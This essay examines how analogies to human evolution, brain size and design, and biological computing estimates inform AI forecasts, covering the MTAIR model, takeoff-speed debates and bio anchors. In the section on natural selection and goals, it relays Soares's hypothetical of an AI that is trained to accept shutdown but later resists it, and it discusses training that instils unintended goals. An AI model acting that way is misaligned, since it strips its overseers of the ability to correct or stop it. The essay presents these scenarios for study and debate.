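# What analogies to evolution, brains and past technologies can tell us about advanced AI

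## How an analogy becomes evidence about AI

People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason by analogy, comparing advanced AI with familiar things such as the evolution of the human mind, the workings of the brain or the history of earlier technologies. The habit took hold when AI systems could do only narrow tasks and there was no machine with the general abilities of a person to study. Forecasters chose different past cases to guide their expectations. Someone thinking of the rise of humans among the apes may expect AI to quickly surpass the human level once it gets near, while someone thinking of steam engines and electricity will probably expect decades of gradual improvement.

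A few terms recur in these disputes. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to predict its outcome. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within that class: if 8 of 40 earlier tunnels ran over budget, the base rate of overruns is 20%. A *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question, and base rates are a common source of priors. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question.

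### Which past cases count

Almost any event belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. An insurer assessing a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons will find different death rates for smokers, runners and fifty-year-olds. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many treat it as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that equates probabilities with frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories have versions of the same flaw, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If Hájek is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling her number an opinion, because she still has to decide which description of the case to base it on.

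According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), someone who makes a great many predictions at once can use statistical tools to keep the reference class problem small across the whole batch, but those tools cannot settle the right probability for any individual case. The arrival of human-level AI is a single event, so this limit applies to predictions about it.

AI is also unusually hard to classify. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, gives the example of a forecaster unsure whether to treat AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species. He distinguishes forecasting from a reference class, which needs a decent number of closely similar cases, from analogy, which can use fewer and less similar ones. He was criticizing the phrase "outside view", which originally meant prediction from the statistics of similar cases. People who discussed AI had come to use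 it also for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. By his rough impression, only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and the rest relied on the good reputation of that method. Some reviewers of the post disagreed with his proposal to drop the phrase, and one still found it useful for separating pattern-based from mechanism-based reasoning. But on Kokotajlo's narrower distinction, the comparisons with human evolution and the human brain are clearly analogies, because human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only once.

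A single case can still support an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form, in which a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. If evolution is the source and AI development is the target, the known resemblance is that a simple procedure improves a system over many rounds by keeping what performs better. The further feature is a quick rise in ability near the human level, which AI development would plausibly share. Known differences weaken the argument. For instance, language came very late in the human lineage, whereas developers have trained AI systems on language from early on.

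The strength of an argument from analogy depends on whether the similarities are relevant, not on how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Philosophers have found no general rule for deciding which similarities are relevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that the shared features should be causally connected, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over. Her test is too strict for mathematics, where good analogies involve no causes, but it suits AI well. Someone who argues from evolution should be able to explain why human abilities rose so fast and whether the cause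 has a counterpart in AI development.

Some analogies are meant to raise the probability of a claim, while others are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin described his comparison between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals in roughly the second way.

### The MTAIR model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) tried to make these judgements explicit. David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led the project, which built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The team drew a much larger map in Analytica, a program for decision models. Each node stands for a claim or a crux, and an arrow between two nodes means that information about one should change the probability of the other. The arrow need not represent a cause, so a fact about early humans might inform an estimate about computers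 without affecting the computers themselves.

The map begins with analogies, both in the original posts and in the team's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Issa Rice and Sammy Martin wrote the relevant post, "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence" (AI Alignment Forum, 2021), according to the forum's index of the sequence, Manheim (2021), *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The project's central term is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can perform almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks, either individually or collectively. The team preferred it to "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms because many readers think those terms imply assumptions about what intelligence is.

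Rice and Martin collected claims from five domains:

- **Human evolution.** Humans outstripped their close relatives in a short evolutionary time. If selection for intelligence had not become much stronger, the later gains were probably no harder to find than the earlier ones.
- **Machine learning.** Fairly simple systems have picked up skills that nobody programmed into them. On the other side, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a field that advanced in leaps would show citations piling up on a few breakthrough papers, and that a normal spread of citations would count against leaps.
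- **Human culture and history.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the scientific method was an organisational insight that suddenly gave people far more control over nature. AI systems might find similar insights, and they would not have to pass ideas along in slow and imprecise speech. They may also have used up such gains before they reach HLMI, since even early systems escape many human limits on communication.
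- **The history of AI.** The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019 is that over 70 years, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods built on human expertise. Chess programs that search deeply are one example.
- **The brain.** A small genome, or a cortex built to one pattern throughout, would suggest that intelligence needs only a simple design.

The model also includes general priors about intelligence, such as whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. Most of the claims, if true, are evidence that progress will be easy. This need not bias the model, as long as its users treat a false claim as evidence against easy progress.

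One of the four resulting estimates is whether marginal intelligence improvements are difficult at HLMI. A *marginal intelligence improvement* is the next small gain in a system's intelligence, and its difficulty is the effort it takes. If the next gains are difficult, HLMI is unlikely to arrive in a sudden burst. Hanson, who had doubts, calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even that would fall far short. So for him much depends on how many such insights there are and how quickly researchers can find them. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021), a later post in the sequence, uses this estimate to help set the chance of a *discontinuity*, defined as a very large and very sudden jump in AI capabilities, with improvement much faster than the earlier trend would have implied.

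Martin and Eth distinguish discontinuities from an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems in a fast feedback loop. The explosion depends on how the difficulty of further improvements grows beyond HLMI, which the model estimates separately. Rice and Martin call improvements "strongly increasingly difficult" if the difficulty grows exponentially or faster. A calculation with invented numbers shows why they chose that threshold. Suppose a system at level 1 supplies one unit of research effort a year, a system at level 2 supplies two units, and so on. If every step up takes two units, the steps take two years, one year, eight months and then six months, so progress speeds up. If instead the effort required doubles at each step (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 units), the steps take two years, two years, two years and eight months, four years, and more than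 six years, so progress slows down even though the system keeps getting smarter. However, whether difficulty grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one.

The model also includes an estimate of whether intelligence has a practical upper limit not far above the human level. Such a limit would stop an intelligence explosion early even if every step below it were easy. Rice and Martin think a limit imposed by physics is less likely than the possibility that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, in which case "far above human" has no clear meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends the view that minds can't be ranked this way.

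The remaining estimate is of what limits progress. If the limit is mainly the intelligence of current systems, each gain eases it and makes the next gain quicker. If outside factors matter more, such as experiments that take months to run, smarter systems will spend much of their time waiting and an explosion becomes unlikely. The four answers can combine in various ways. For example, if gains are easy at HLMI but then become steeply harder, the result would be a sudden arrival without an explosion.

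### From claims to probabilities

Rice and Martin use a naive Bayes classifier for the two estimates about difficulty. This is a simple application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. For each claim, the user judges whether it is true of its own domain and how relevant it is to AI. Relevance is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the claim in a world where improvements at HLMI are easy, divided by its probability in a world where they are hard. A ratio of 1 means that the claim has no bearing on AI.

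The model is probably most useful for keeping these questions apart. An anthropologist can judge whether intelligence rose unusually fast among hominins, the species closer to modern humans than to chimpanzees, but her training does not equip her to judge what that implies for machines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds between "easy" and "hard", and that the claim about hominins has a 60% chance of being true in the easy world and a 40% chance in the hard one. If the claim is certainly true, the probability of "easy" rises from 50% to 60%. If the anthropologist is only 80% sure of it, the probability rises to 56%. If she is certain, but the claim has a 52% chance of being true in the easy world and a 48% chance in the hard one, the probability rises only to 52%. More fossil evidence for the claim cannot raise it further, because she is already certain.

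Rice and Martin published no probabilities of their own, so invented numbers have to serve for the whole calculation too. The rule for several claims is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio 5

If we start at even odds and treat one claim from each of the five domains as true, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds that improvements are easy rise to about 7.6 to 1, a probability of about 88%. None of the claims is strong evidence by itself.

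That multiplication is valid only if the claims are independent given the answer, meaning that someone who already knew whether improvements were easy or hard would learn nothing about one claim from hearing another. The classifier is called "naive" because it assumes this, and the assumption looks doubtful here. The claims about evolution, culture and the brain all concern the same species, and they may restate one fact, that a primate with a fairly ordinary primate brain came to dominate the planet in a short time. If so, the three claims should count once, which reduces the product to 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4, and the probability to 77%. The two remaining claims may also overlap, because recent machine learning is part of the history from which Sutton drew his lesson. If they too count as one, the probability falls to 69%.

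The same mistake can also happen in reverse. A contributor to the project wrote in the comments on the post that the team should have included another crux, that the human brain appears to be a scaled-up version of a generic primate brain. Adding this as a sixth claim with the same ratio would raise the total from 88% to 92%, although it may only restate the evolutionary evidence. The total therefore depends partly on how finely someone divides a single body of evidence. And if some of the five analogies show only that an idea is worth considering, a ratio as high as 1.5 seems hard to justify for them.

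An early commenter raised a different problem, this one with the machine-learning claim. HLMI may depend on one or a few big insights that researchers have not yet had. Using today's methods would then be like trying to reach the moon by climbing taller trees, and improving them would look hard. Progress could still be very fast once the missing insights came. The commenter leaned towards this view and pointed out that it makes a fast takeoff more likely, as does the opposite view that the decisive insight has already happened.

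The objection can reduce the weight of the machine-learning evidence to zero. Suppose, as before, that the claim that current machine learning shows easy improvements has a 40% chance of being true in the hard world. Suppose also that the insight has already come in half of the easy worlds, where the claim has a 60% chance, and is still to come in the other half, where the claim has a 20% chance. The average over the easy worlds is then 40%, the same as in the hard world. The likelihood ratio is 1, so neither success nor failure in today's systems is evidence about HLMI.

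The project team mostly agreed in their reply. A big breakthrough is one way improvements could be easy at HLMI, but the team did not want to name the node after it because some people expect the jump to come from something much smaller, such as changing one setting in the training procedure. Later posts in the sequence treat these routes separately. The commenter still wanted the node to specify whether "machine learning" meant today's algorithms or whichever ones eventually produce HLMI. That seems right, since the likelihood ratio depends on which is meant.

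The team hoped to get real numbers from experts and to let users substitute their own. In the last post of the sequence, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2021), Manheim was still asking readers what would be useful and how to proceed. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and analysts usually convey uncertainty through narratives and sets of scenarios instead of stated probabilities.

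## Human evolution as evidence about speed and goals

People draw two lessons from human evolution, one about speed and one about goals, and someone can accept either without the other. The first is that AI abilities might leap when they get near the human level, as human abilities once did. The second is that training may produce AI systems that pursue something their developers never intended, just as natural selection favoured whatever spread genes but produced people who use contraception.

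### The hominid variation argument

The argument about speed is known as the *hominid variation argument*. Yudkowsky gave a detailed version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report on how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not.
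2. The record of hominid evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns. If each improvement to the brain had been ten times as hard to find as the one before, evolution should have taken about ten times as long over it, and apparently it didn't.
3. Evolution did not become a better search method along the way. Nothing as important as the origin of sexual reproduction happened in that period.
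4. It is a very inefficient method, which relies on random mutation and recombination and has no foresight.

If a process as crude as evolution kept finding improvements at a steady rate, researchers who understand what they are changing should find them faster. A system that improves itself would also use each improvement to find the next. Yudkowsky therefore expected such a system either to get stuck early or to start improving very rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between. He admitted that the second premise is hard to quantify.

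The argument also depends on selection for intelligence having been fairly steady. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce in its present surroundings, and for most of the history of life that was not a talent for technology or for learning from others. On his account, chimpanzees are bad at these things because selection had hardly favoured them, and these abilities improved quickly once it did. Similarly, a physicist who takes up abstract algebra at thirty may master it in months, so her skill at algebra would jump suddenly even though her mathematical ability had grown steadily for years. Christiano expected no neglected ability to improve so suddenly in AI, because developers select systems for their usefulness all along.

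Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that developers may also aim at the wrong target for a time. If they overlook a simple but powerful change for years while their hardware improves, they could get a large jump when someone makes that change. He put the chance that developers will continually pursue all such changes at about 30%, and called his numbers very rough.

Ngo also wondered whether culture is of little use to an animal until it can copy others reliably. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill reaches an average of ten holders, including its inventor, before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it reaches twenty. This small gain in accuracy doubles how long a discovery lasts, so the value of culture could rise abruptly whatever selection had favoured before. But some skills are easier to copy than others, as catching a fish is easier than building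 a house, so the number of skills that survive may still grow smoothly as copying improves.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano, adds that developers mostly optimise narrow stand-ins for intelligence, such as performance at a game. It also treats human evolution as weak evidence for sudden progress. Evolution moves in small steps, so if it brought rapid change, some small changes must produce large gains, and AI developers could find such changes too. A commenter answered that if selection for intelligence began only recently, all we know is that progress was fairly fast once it began. That reading seems better, because we know little about when this selection began or how strong it was.

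### Culture and the sharp left turn

Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from culture. Humans keep what earlier generations learned, and there are far more of them to add to it. Yudkowsky considered whether this was a one-time gain that AI could not repeat, but doubted it for two reasons. First, chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so individual intelligence matters too. Second, humans may be only slightly past the threshold for accumulating knowledge, since they cannot copy themselves or pass on a complete skill the way an AI might. But he acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little could matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. He thought it would be hard to settle the question from growth records alone.

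Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, used the cultural explanation to argue that forecasters should drop the comparison altogether. He was arguing against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well far outside its training, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it will break down.

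In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that human progress sped up because culture began to preserve what individuals learned. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the mix of genes carries over. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one update in that time. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what brains learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Brains had already been learning quickly for a very long time, so they need not have suddenly improved for progress to speed up.

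According to Pope, AI developers have no such loss to end. They train networks by *gradient descent*, repeatedly adjusting a network's weights to reduce its measured error, and they put most of their computing power into one large run instead of millions of small learners that they later delete. New models usually start from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would add little. If every model used ten times the computation of its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest one.

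Pope still thought progress could become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather new training data for themselves. He expected this jump to be smaller than the one culture brought, and thought developers could study it in advance on existing systems.

This account has to explain why other animals, which also learn from their parents, did not advance as rapidly as humans did. Pope answers that they can pass on only a fixed amount, so each generation gets the same advantage beyond what its genes provide, whereas human culture can pass on more and more. That may be right, but it means the decisive change was the ability to keep accumulating learning across generations, because passing on some learning was not enough.

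The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the word "no" in Pope's title. In his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he imagines that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that this history would have made a sharp left turn in AI seem less likely, so the actual history must make it seem at least a little more likely.

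Pope replied in the comments that the imagined world is close to impossible. He argued that the human leap was almost certain once culture began, whether or not optimisation generally tends to produce sudden leaps. In the MTAIR model's terms, the likelihood ratio is about 1. His logic is sound for anyone who is sure of his explanation, but someone less sure should give the human case some weight. Mowshowitz conceded that if the leap was inevitable, people should discuss its causes directly. He also thought the two remaining routes to fast progress looked a lot like culture, since AI systems that improve AI training resemble people who work out how to teach other people.

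Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much, but he still expects a similar leap. He argues that human progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the ones that hold up, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explained only the sharing. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and nobody to mark their work, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes thought AI could learn in this open-ended way only where something outside the system, such as the rules of chess or a program that verifies proofs, checked the answers.

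An AI with all three ingredients in every field could go far beyond human knowledge, as modern science has gone beyond that of ancient Egypt. People made that progress with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, so similar progress by an AI would not require larger models or AI systems that design their successors. Byrnes guessed that it would take longer than a single training run, maybe a couple of years.

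In January 2025, he thought released models lacked the full set, because they could judge ideas but could not permanently correct what they knew based on those judgements. He also noted that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. AI systems have since settled several. That is a real change, but people can check the answers in mathematics, and his argument was mainly about fields such as economics and military strategy, where they often can't.

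### Long reasoning and agents that share work

Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. A commenter on Pope's post asked whether this makes the comparison to evolution apt again, because a long chain of reasoning is a bit like a lifetime. The model takes many steps before training adjusts it according to the result.

Another commenter pointed out two differences. Training can adjust the network in response to the reasoning itself, whereas genes cannot record what an animal saw. The model also keeps its earlier learning, including what it knows about human values, when it starts the next problem, while a newborn animal has to start over. These differences seem large enough that long reasoning alone does not make the comparison with evolution valid again.

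Agents that work for long periods are a closer match. If an agent learns something on the job and nobody stores it, the lesson is lost when the job ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Agents can preserve some of what they learn by leaving notes for one another, and developers can preserve some by training the next model on the agents' work. The size of the resulting jump would depend on how much learning was previously being lost. Suppose, for illustration, that agents do ten times as much learning at work as they did in training and lose all of it. Keeping everything would multiply the total retained learning by eleven, which is a large increase but far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

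Byrnes's version does not depend on that ratio. If agents can judge their own ideas in any field and build on the good ones, they could keep improving for as long as they run, even if they were losing little before. So shared work among agents does make a leap more plausible, but mainly for Byrnes's reasons, because the agents' ability to tell which of their conclusions are worth keeping matters more than how much they remember.

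### What natural selection suggests about goals

*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success in passing on its genes through its offspring and other relatives. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it. They could not have done either for the sake of their genes, because they did not know genes existed. Soares points out that when humans became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

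The weak conclusion is that intense selection for one thing *can* produce a mind that wants something else. A single case is enough to establish this, and critics generally grant it. Pope thinks the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness was easy to predict from the way evolution works, and Byrnes accepts evolution as an existence proof. The strong conclusion is that AI training *will* have this result unless developers find a way to prevent it. That follows only if training shares whatever caused the mismatch in evolution.

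Soares suggests that training pushes a system strongly towards general competence because it can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks. Nothing pushes it as strongly towards one particular goal, he argues, because a competent mind can pursue almost any goal. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to follow instructions and let its operators remove it from play. The training appears to work until the system becomes far more capable, realizes that being shut down would interfere with whatever it wants, and begins to resist. Soares acknowledges that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee such problems, which gives them a better chance of avoiding them.

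Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer analogy to AI training than natural selection is, because breeders deliberately choose what they select for. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggested that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely do so in the situations people face today. If friendly and very capable people continued the breeding carefully, he thought it might keep working far beyond present human abilities.

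Kaj Sotala, whose view Byrnes discusses, questions whether evolution ever selected for fitness in the relevant sense. Evolution favours particular traits, and which traits it favours changes over time. In England, dark peppered moths did better while soot blackened the trees, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, so it would be odd to expect moths, or people, to pursue fitness itself. Humans still want much of what their ancestors wanted, including sweet food, sex and children. On this view, evolution may be mild evidence that the goals an AI acquires in training will last.

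The breeding comparison weakens the strong conclusion, since developers can keep selecting for the behaviour they want. But breeders have never had to manage an animal more intelligent than themselves, and good behaviour at one level of ability may be weak evidence about motives at a much higher one. Soares observes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this is no reason to think that a much more intelligent chimpanzee would be more likely than a much more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness.

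Another objection is that evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn from experience, while gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking. Pope concludes that people in the modern world are like a new system trained from the start on different data, rather than a trained system that has met unfamiliar conditions, so it is no surprise that they behave differently from their ancestors. Mowshowitz finds this less comforting than Pope does, because if a mind's goals depend so heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep changing those details as they build more capable systems have reason to worry.

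Byrnes largely accepts Pope's objection and changes the story to address it. He imagines a minor god called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns and innate drives, such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Africa, sees that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the appetite she designed. Ev resembles a programmer who writes a learning algorithm and its rewards, so the story does not rely on a likeness between natural selection and gradient descent. Her creatures surprise her because they kept inventing new options.

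A commenter replied that developers give AI systems a far more detailed account of what they want than Ev gave humans. Language models learn from court judgments, works of philosophy and millions of stories about how people felt, and some developers also train them on written rules of conduct. This is probably the most important difference for current models. Byrnes worries that a model may understand all of this and still not be motivated by it in a way that lasts once the model makes discoveries of its own.

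Humans have multiplied to more than eight billion, and Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both argued that evolution did rather well by the standard of reproductive success. As Byrnes summarises their case, most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets.

He answers that people who truly wanted to spread their genes would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, and that women in most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population stable. Fitness is also relative to the rest of the species, so the growth of the whole species doesn't measure it. Success so far doesn't settle the future either. If people someday replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on exactly what she had wanted. Either wish would have led her to design the same early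 humans.

Even if an AI's goals differ from the intended ones, the difference may not be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines this question and criticises one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Supervision also matters a great deal. Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can test their systems, examine their internal workings and correct them as they run. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a difference. He is pessimistic because he expects people to want AI systems that can run a company or do research on their own, and nobody can test in advance how such a system will respond to ideas it has not yet had.

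## Brain size, brain design and the computing power of brains

Humans probably got so far ahead of the other apes partly because of their brains. Brains are easier to measure than selection pressures, because anatomists can weigh them and count their cells.

### Size

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes what it calls the brain scaling argument, which it treats as closely related to the hominid variation argument. A chimpanzee's brain has about 28 billion neurons and a human's about 86 billion. If that threefold difference explains why humans build rockets while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, then ability must rise steeply with brain size, and an AI developer who triples the hardware might see an equally large leap.

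African elephants are a problem for the idea that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports that their brains have 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, so by this measure elephants should outclass people about as much as people outclass chimpanzees. But *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that elephants are worse than chimpanzees at using tools and at recognising themselves in a mirror.

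The usual reply is that it matters where the neurons are. In the elephant, 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of the planning and reasoning, weighs more than twice as much as the human cortex but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in the average human. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that the elephant's huge cerebellum may be related to its trunk, which contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle.

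That puts humans back on top, and the elephant's trunk gives a reason to discount the cerebellum that doesn't assume humans should rank first. But cortical counts also vary among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Within each study, some people had about twice as many as others. The lowest count was 7.2 billion, closer to the elephant's figure than to the usual human average. Some of the spread between studies may come from different counting methods. Still, if having three times as many cortical neurons explains why humans developed spaceflight and elephants didn't, a twofold difference between people should also have dramatic effects.

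Among humans, brain size correlates only modestly with intelligence. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) cites correlations between the two within humans, within rats and across species. For humans, it cites Michael McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis, which found a correlation of 0.33 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Later, larger analyses found a weaker correlation. Even at 0.33, brain volume accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores (0.33 squared).

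Most of the variation among people must therefore come from something else, and some forecasters take that variation as evidence that a mind can be better than the typical human one without a new design. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, had the same basic brain design as everyone else. The effects of stimulants also suggest that the human brain has room to improve. They sometimes improve people's thinking, but if the brain were already at a peak, crude chemical changes should almost always make it worse. Better minds may still be hard to produce, since people like von Neumann are rare and a drug that sharpens attention for an afternoon may do harm in other ways.

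AI Impacts argues that even if size matters enormously, it would not by itself produce a sudden leap. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would buy it early and would already be using vast amounts by the time AI approached the human level. A sudden leap would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for instance because someone found an algorithm that made much better use of large machines, so the argument from scaling also depends on an argument about design.

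### Design

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has perhaps 10^15 connections. Even if the genome described nothing else, it would have only one bit for every 170,000 connections or so, far too few for a wiring diagram. Yudkowsky concluded that the design of the brain must be fairly simple. On this view, genes specify how to grow a network that can learn, and the remaining detail comes from learning.

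The calculation limits only what is inborn. A child learns language, faces and how objects fall from its surroundings, so the resulting mind can be much more complicated than the genome. A short program may also be hard to find or impractical to run. Salamon and colleagues describe general-purpose learning algorithms that fit in 100 lines of Python and would eventually predict any data source as well as any computable method could, but these algorithms need infinite computing power.

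The cortex provides a second argument for simplicity, because it looks fairly uniform and its regions can take over one another's functions. When experimenters rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally relays sound, the auditory regions came to process vision. Some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, apparently with help from regions that sighted people use for vision. A single learning method that works on whatever signals arrive would explain both cases.

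However, the cortex has specialised regions in much the same places in everyone. This is some evidence that evolution built a separate mechanism for each task, but a common method could produce a similar map, because the nerves from the eyes and ears also arrive at the same places in everyone. The ferret experiments show that auditory cortex can handle vision, but not that it does so as well as visual cortex. The cortex probably uses a common method with a good deal of local adjustment.

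In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He thought complex systems also needed a lot of good content, which many separate projects would have to build up and trade. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a fairly plain architecture and no component for programming, yet it could write a small working app from a short description. This suggests that Hanson was right that content matters but wrong about the need for many hand-built parts, since GPT-3 got its content from its training text.

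Salamon and colleagues expected that if intelligence had a simple design, human-level AI would arrive through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. AI Impacts says this depends on whether the breakthrough is still to come. If researchers already have the simple method, they mostly need to gather enough hardware, which would usually mean steady progress. Progress since GPT-3 looks closer to that, so evidence that intelligence is simple is no longer much evidence that human-level AI will arrive suddenly.

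### Computing power

If hardware is what remains, the obvious question is how much. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to answer it with *biological anchors*, estimates of the computing power that advanced AI needs, each taken from a quantity in biology. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 of them. Cotra used six anchors:

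- **Lifetime:** the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At her central figure of 10^15 operations a second, 30 years (about a billion seconds) comes to roughly 10^24.
- **Evolution:** the computation in all the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past, which comes to more than 10^40.
- **Genome:** the training of a network with about as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes.
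- **Three neural-network anchors:** the training of a network about as powerful as a brain, where the system must act for a short, medium or long time before it learns whether it did well.

That waiting time, the *horizon*, greatly affects how much computation training takes. Suppose a network running at 10^15 operations a second needs 10^14 training examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^29 operations. If each lasts a day, it takes about 10^34, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10^36.

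Cotra averaged the anchors, giving more weight to those she found more plausible, and estimated when developers could afford that much computing power. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the method could not work. Nobody knew how to build advanced AI, so he saw no reason why numbers from biology should predict how much computing power it would need. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, and compared the situation to 1900, when no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane. He thought that either deep learning would succeed soon or people would find something better before the 2050s, and in either case he expected advanced AI earlier than Cotra did.

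Scott Alexander's February 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the forecast's error mainly to one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had relied chiefly on a study of image classifiers, in which the requirement halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She estimated gains of about 30% a year, but the research group Epoch AI later measured about 200%, a threefold annual gain. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected *effective compute* (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that is a factor of 1.5 million instead of about 2,200. When a reviewer put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the predicted date moved from 2043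 to 2030.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, but that one bad input may not fully explain the forecast's error. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that when Cotra later shortened her own forecast, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Since several different changes to the model can produce an earlier date, errors in several inputs could have made the original date too late.

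*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* is harsher. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. For example, multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two usually gives a product off by a factor of four or five. That fails if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the quantity being estimated. Nematodes (tiny worms) account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and the post takes this as a sign that the estimation process had gone wrong. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel, and that removing them barely changes the forecast. This defends the date better than the method, since an average can be sensible even when some of its inputs are meaningless.

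The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Around 2024, developers began letting models do much more computation while answering. Alexander doesn't count this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, but according to the reply, it changed the relationship between computation and ability that Cotra relied on.

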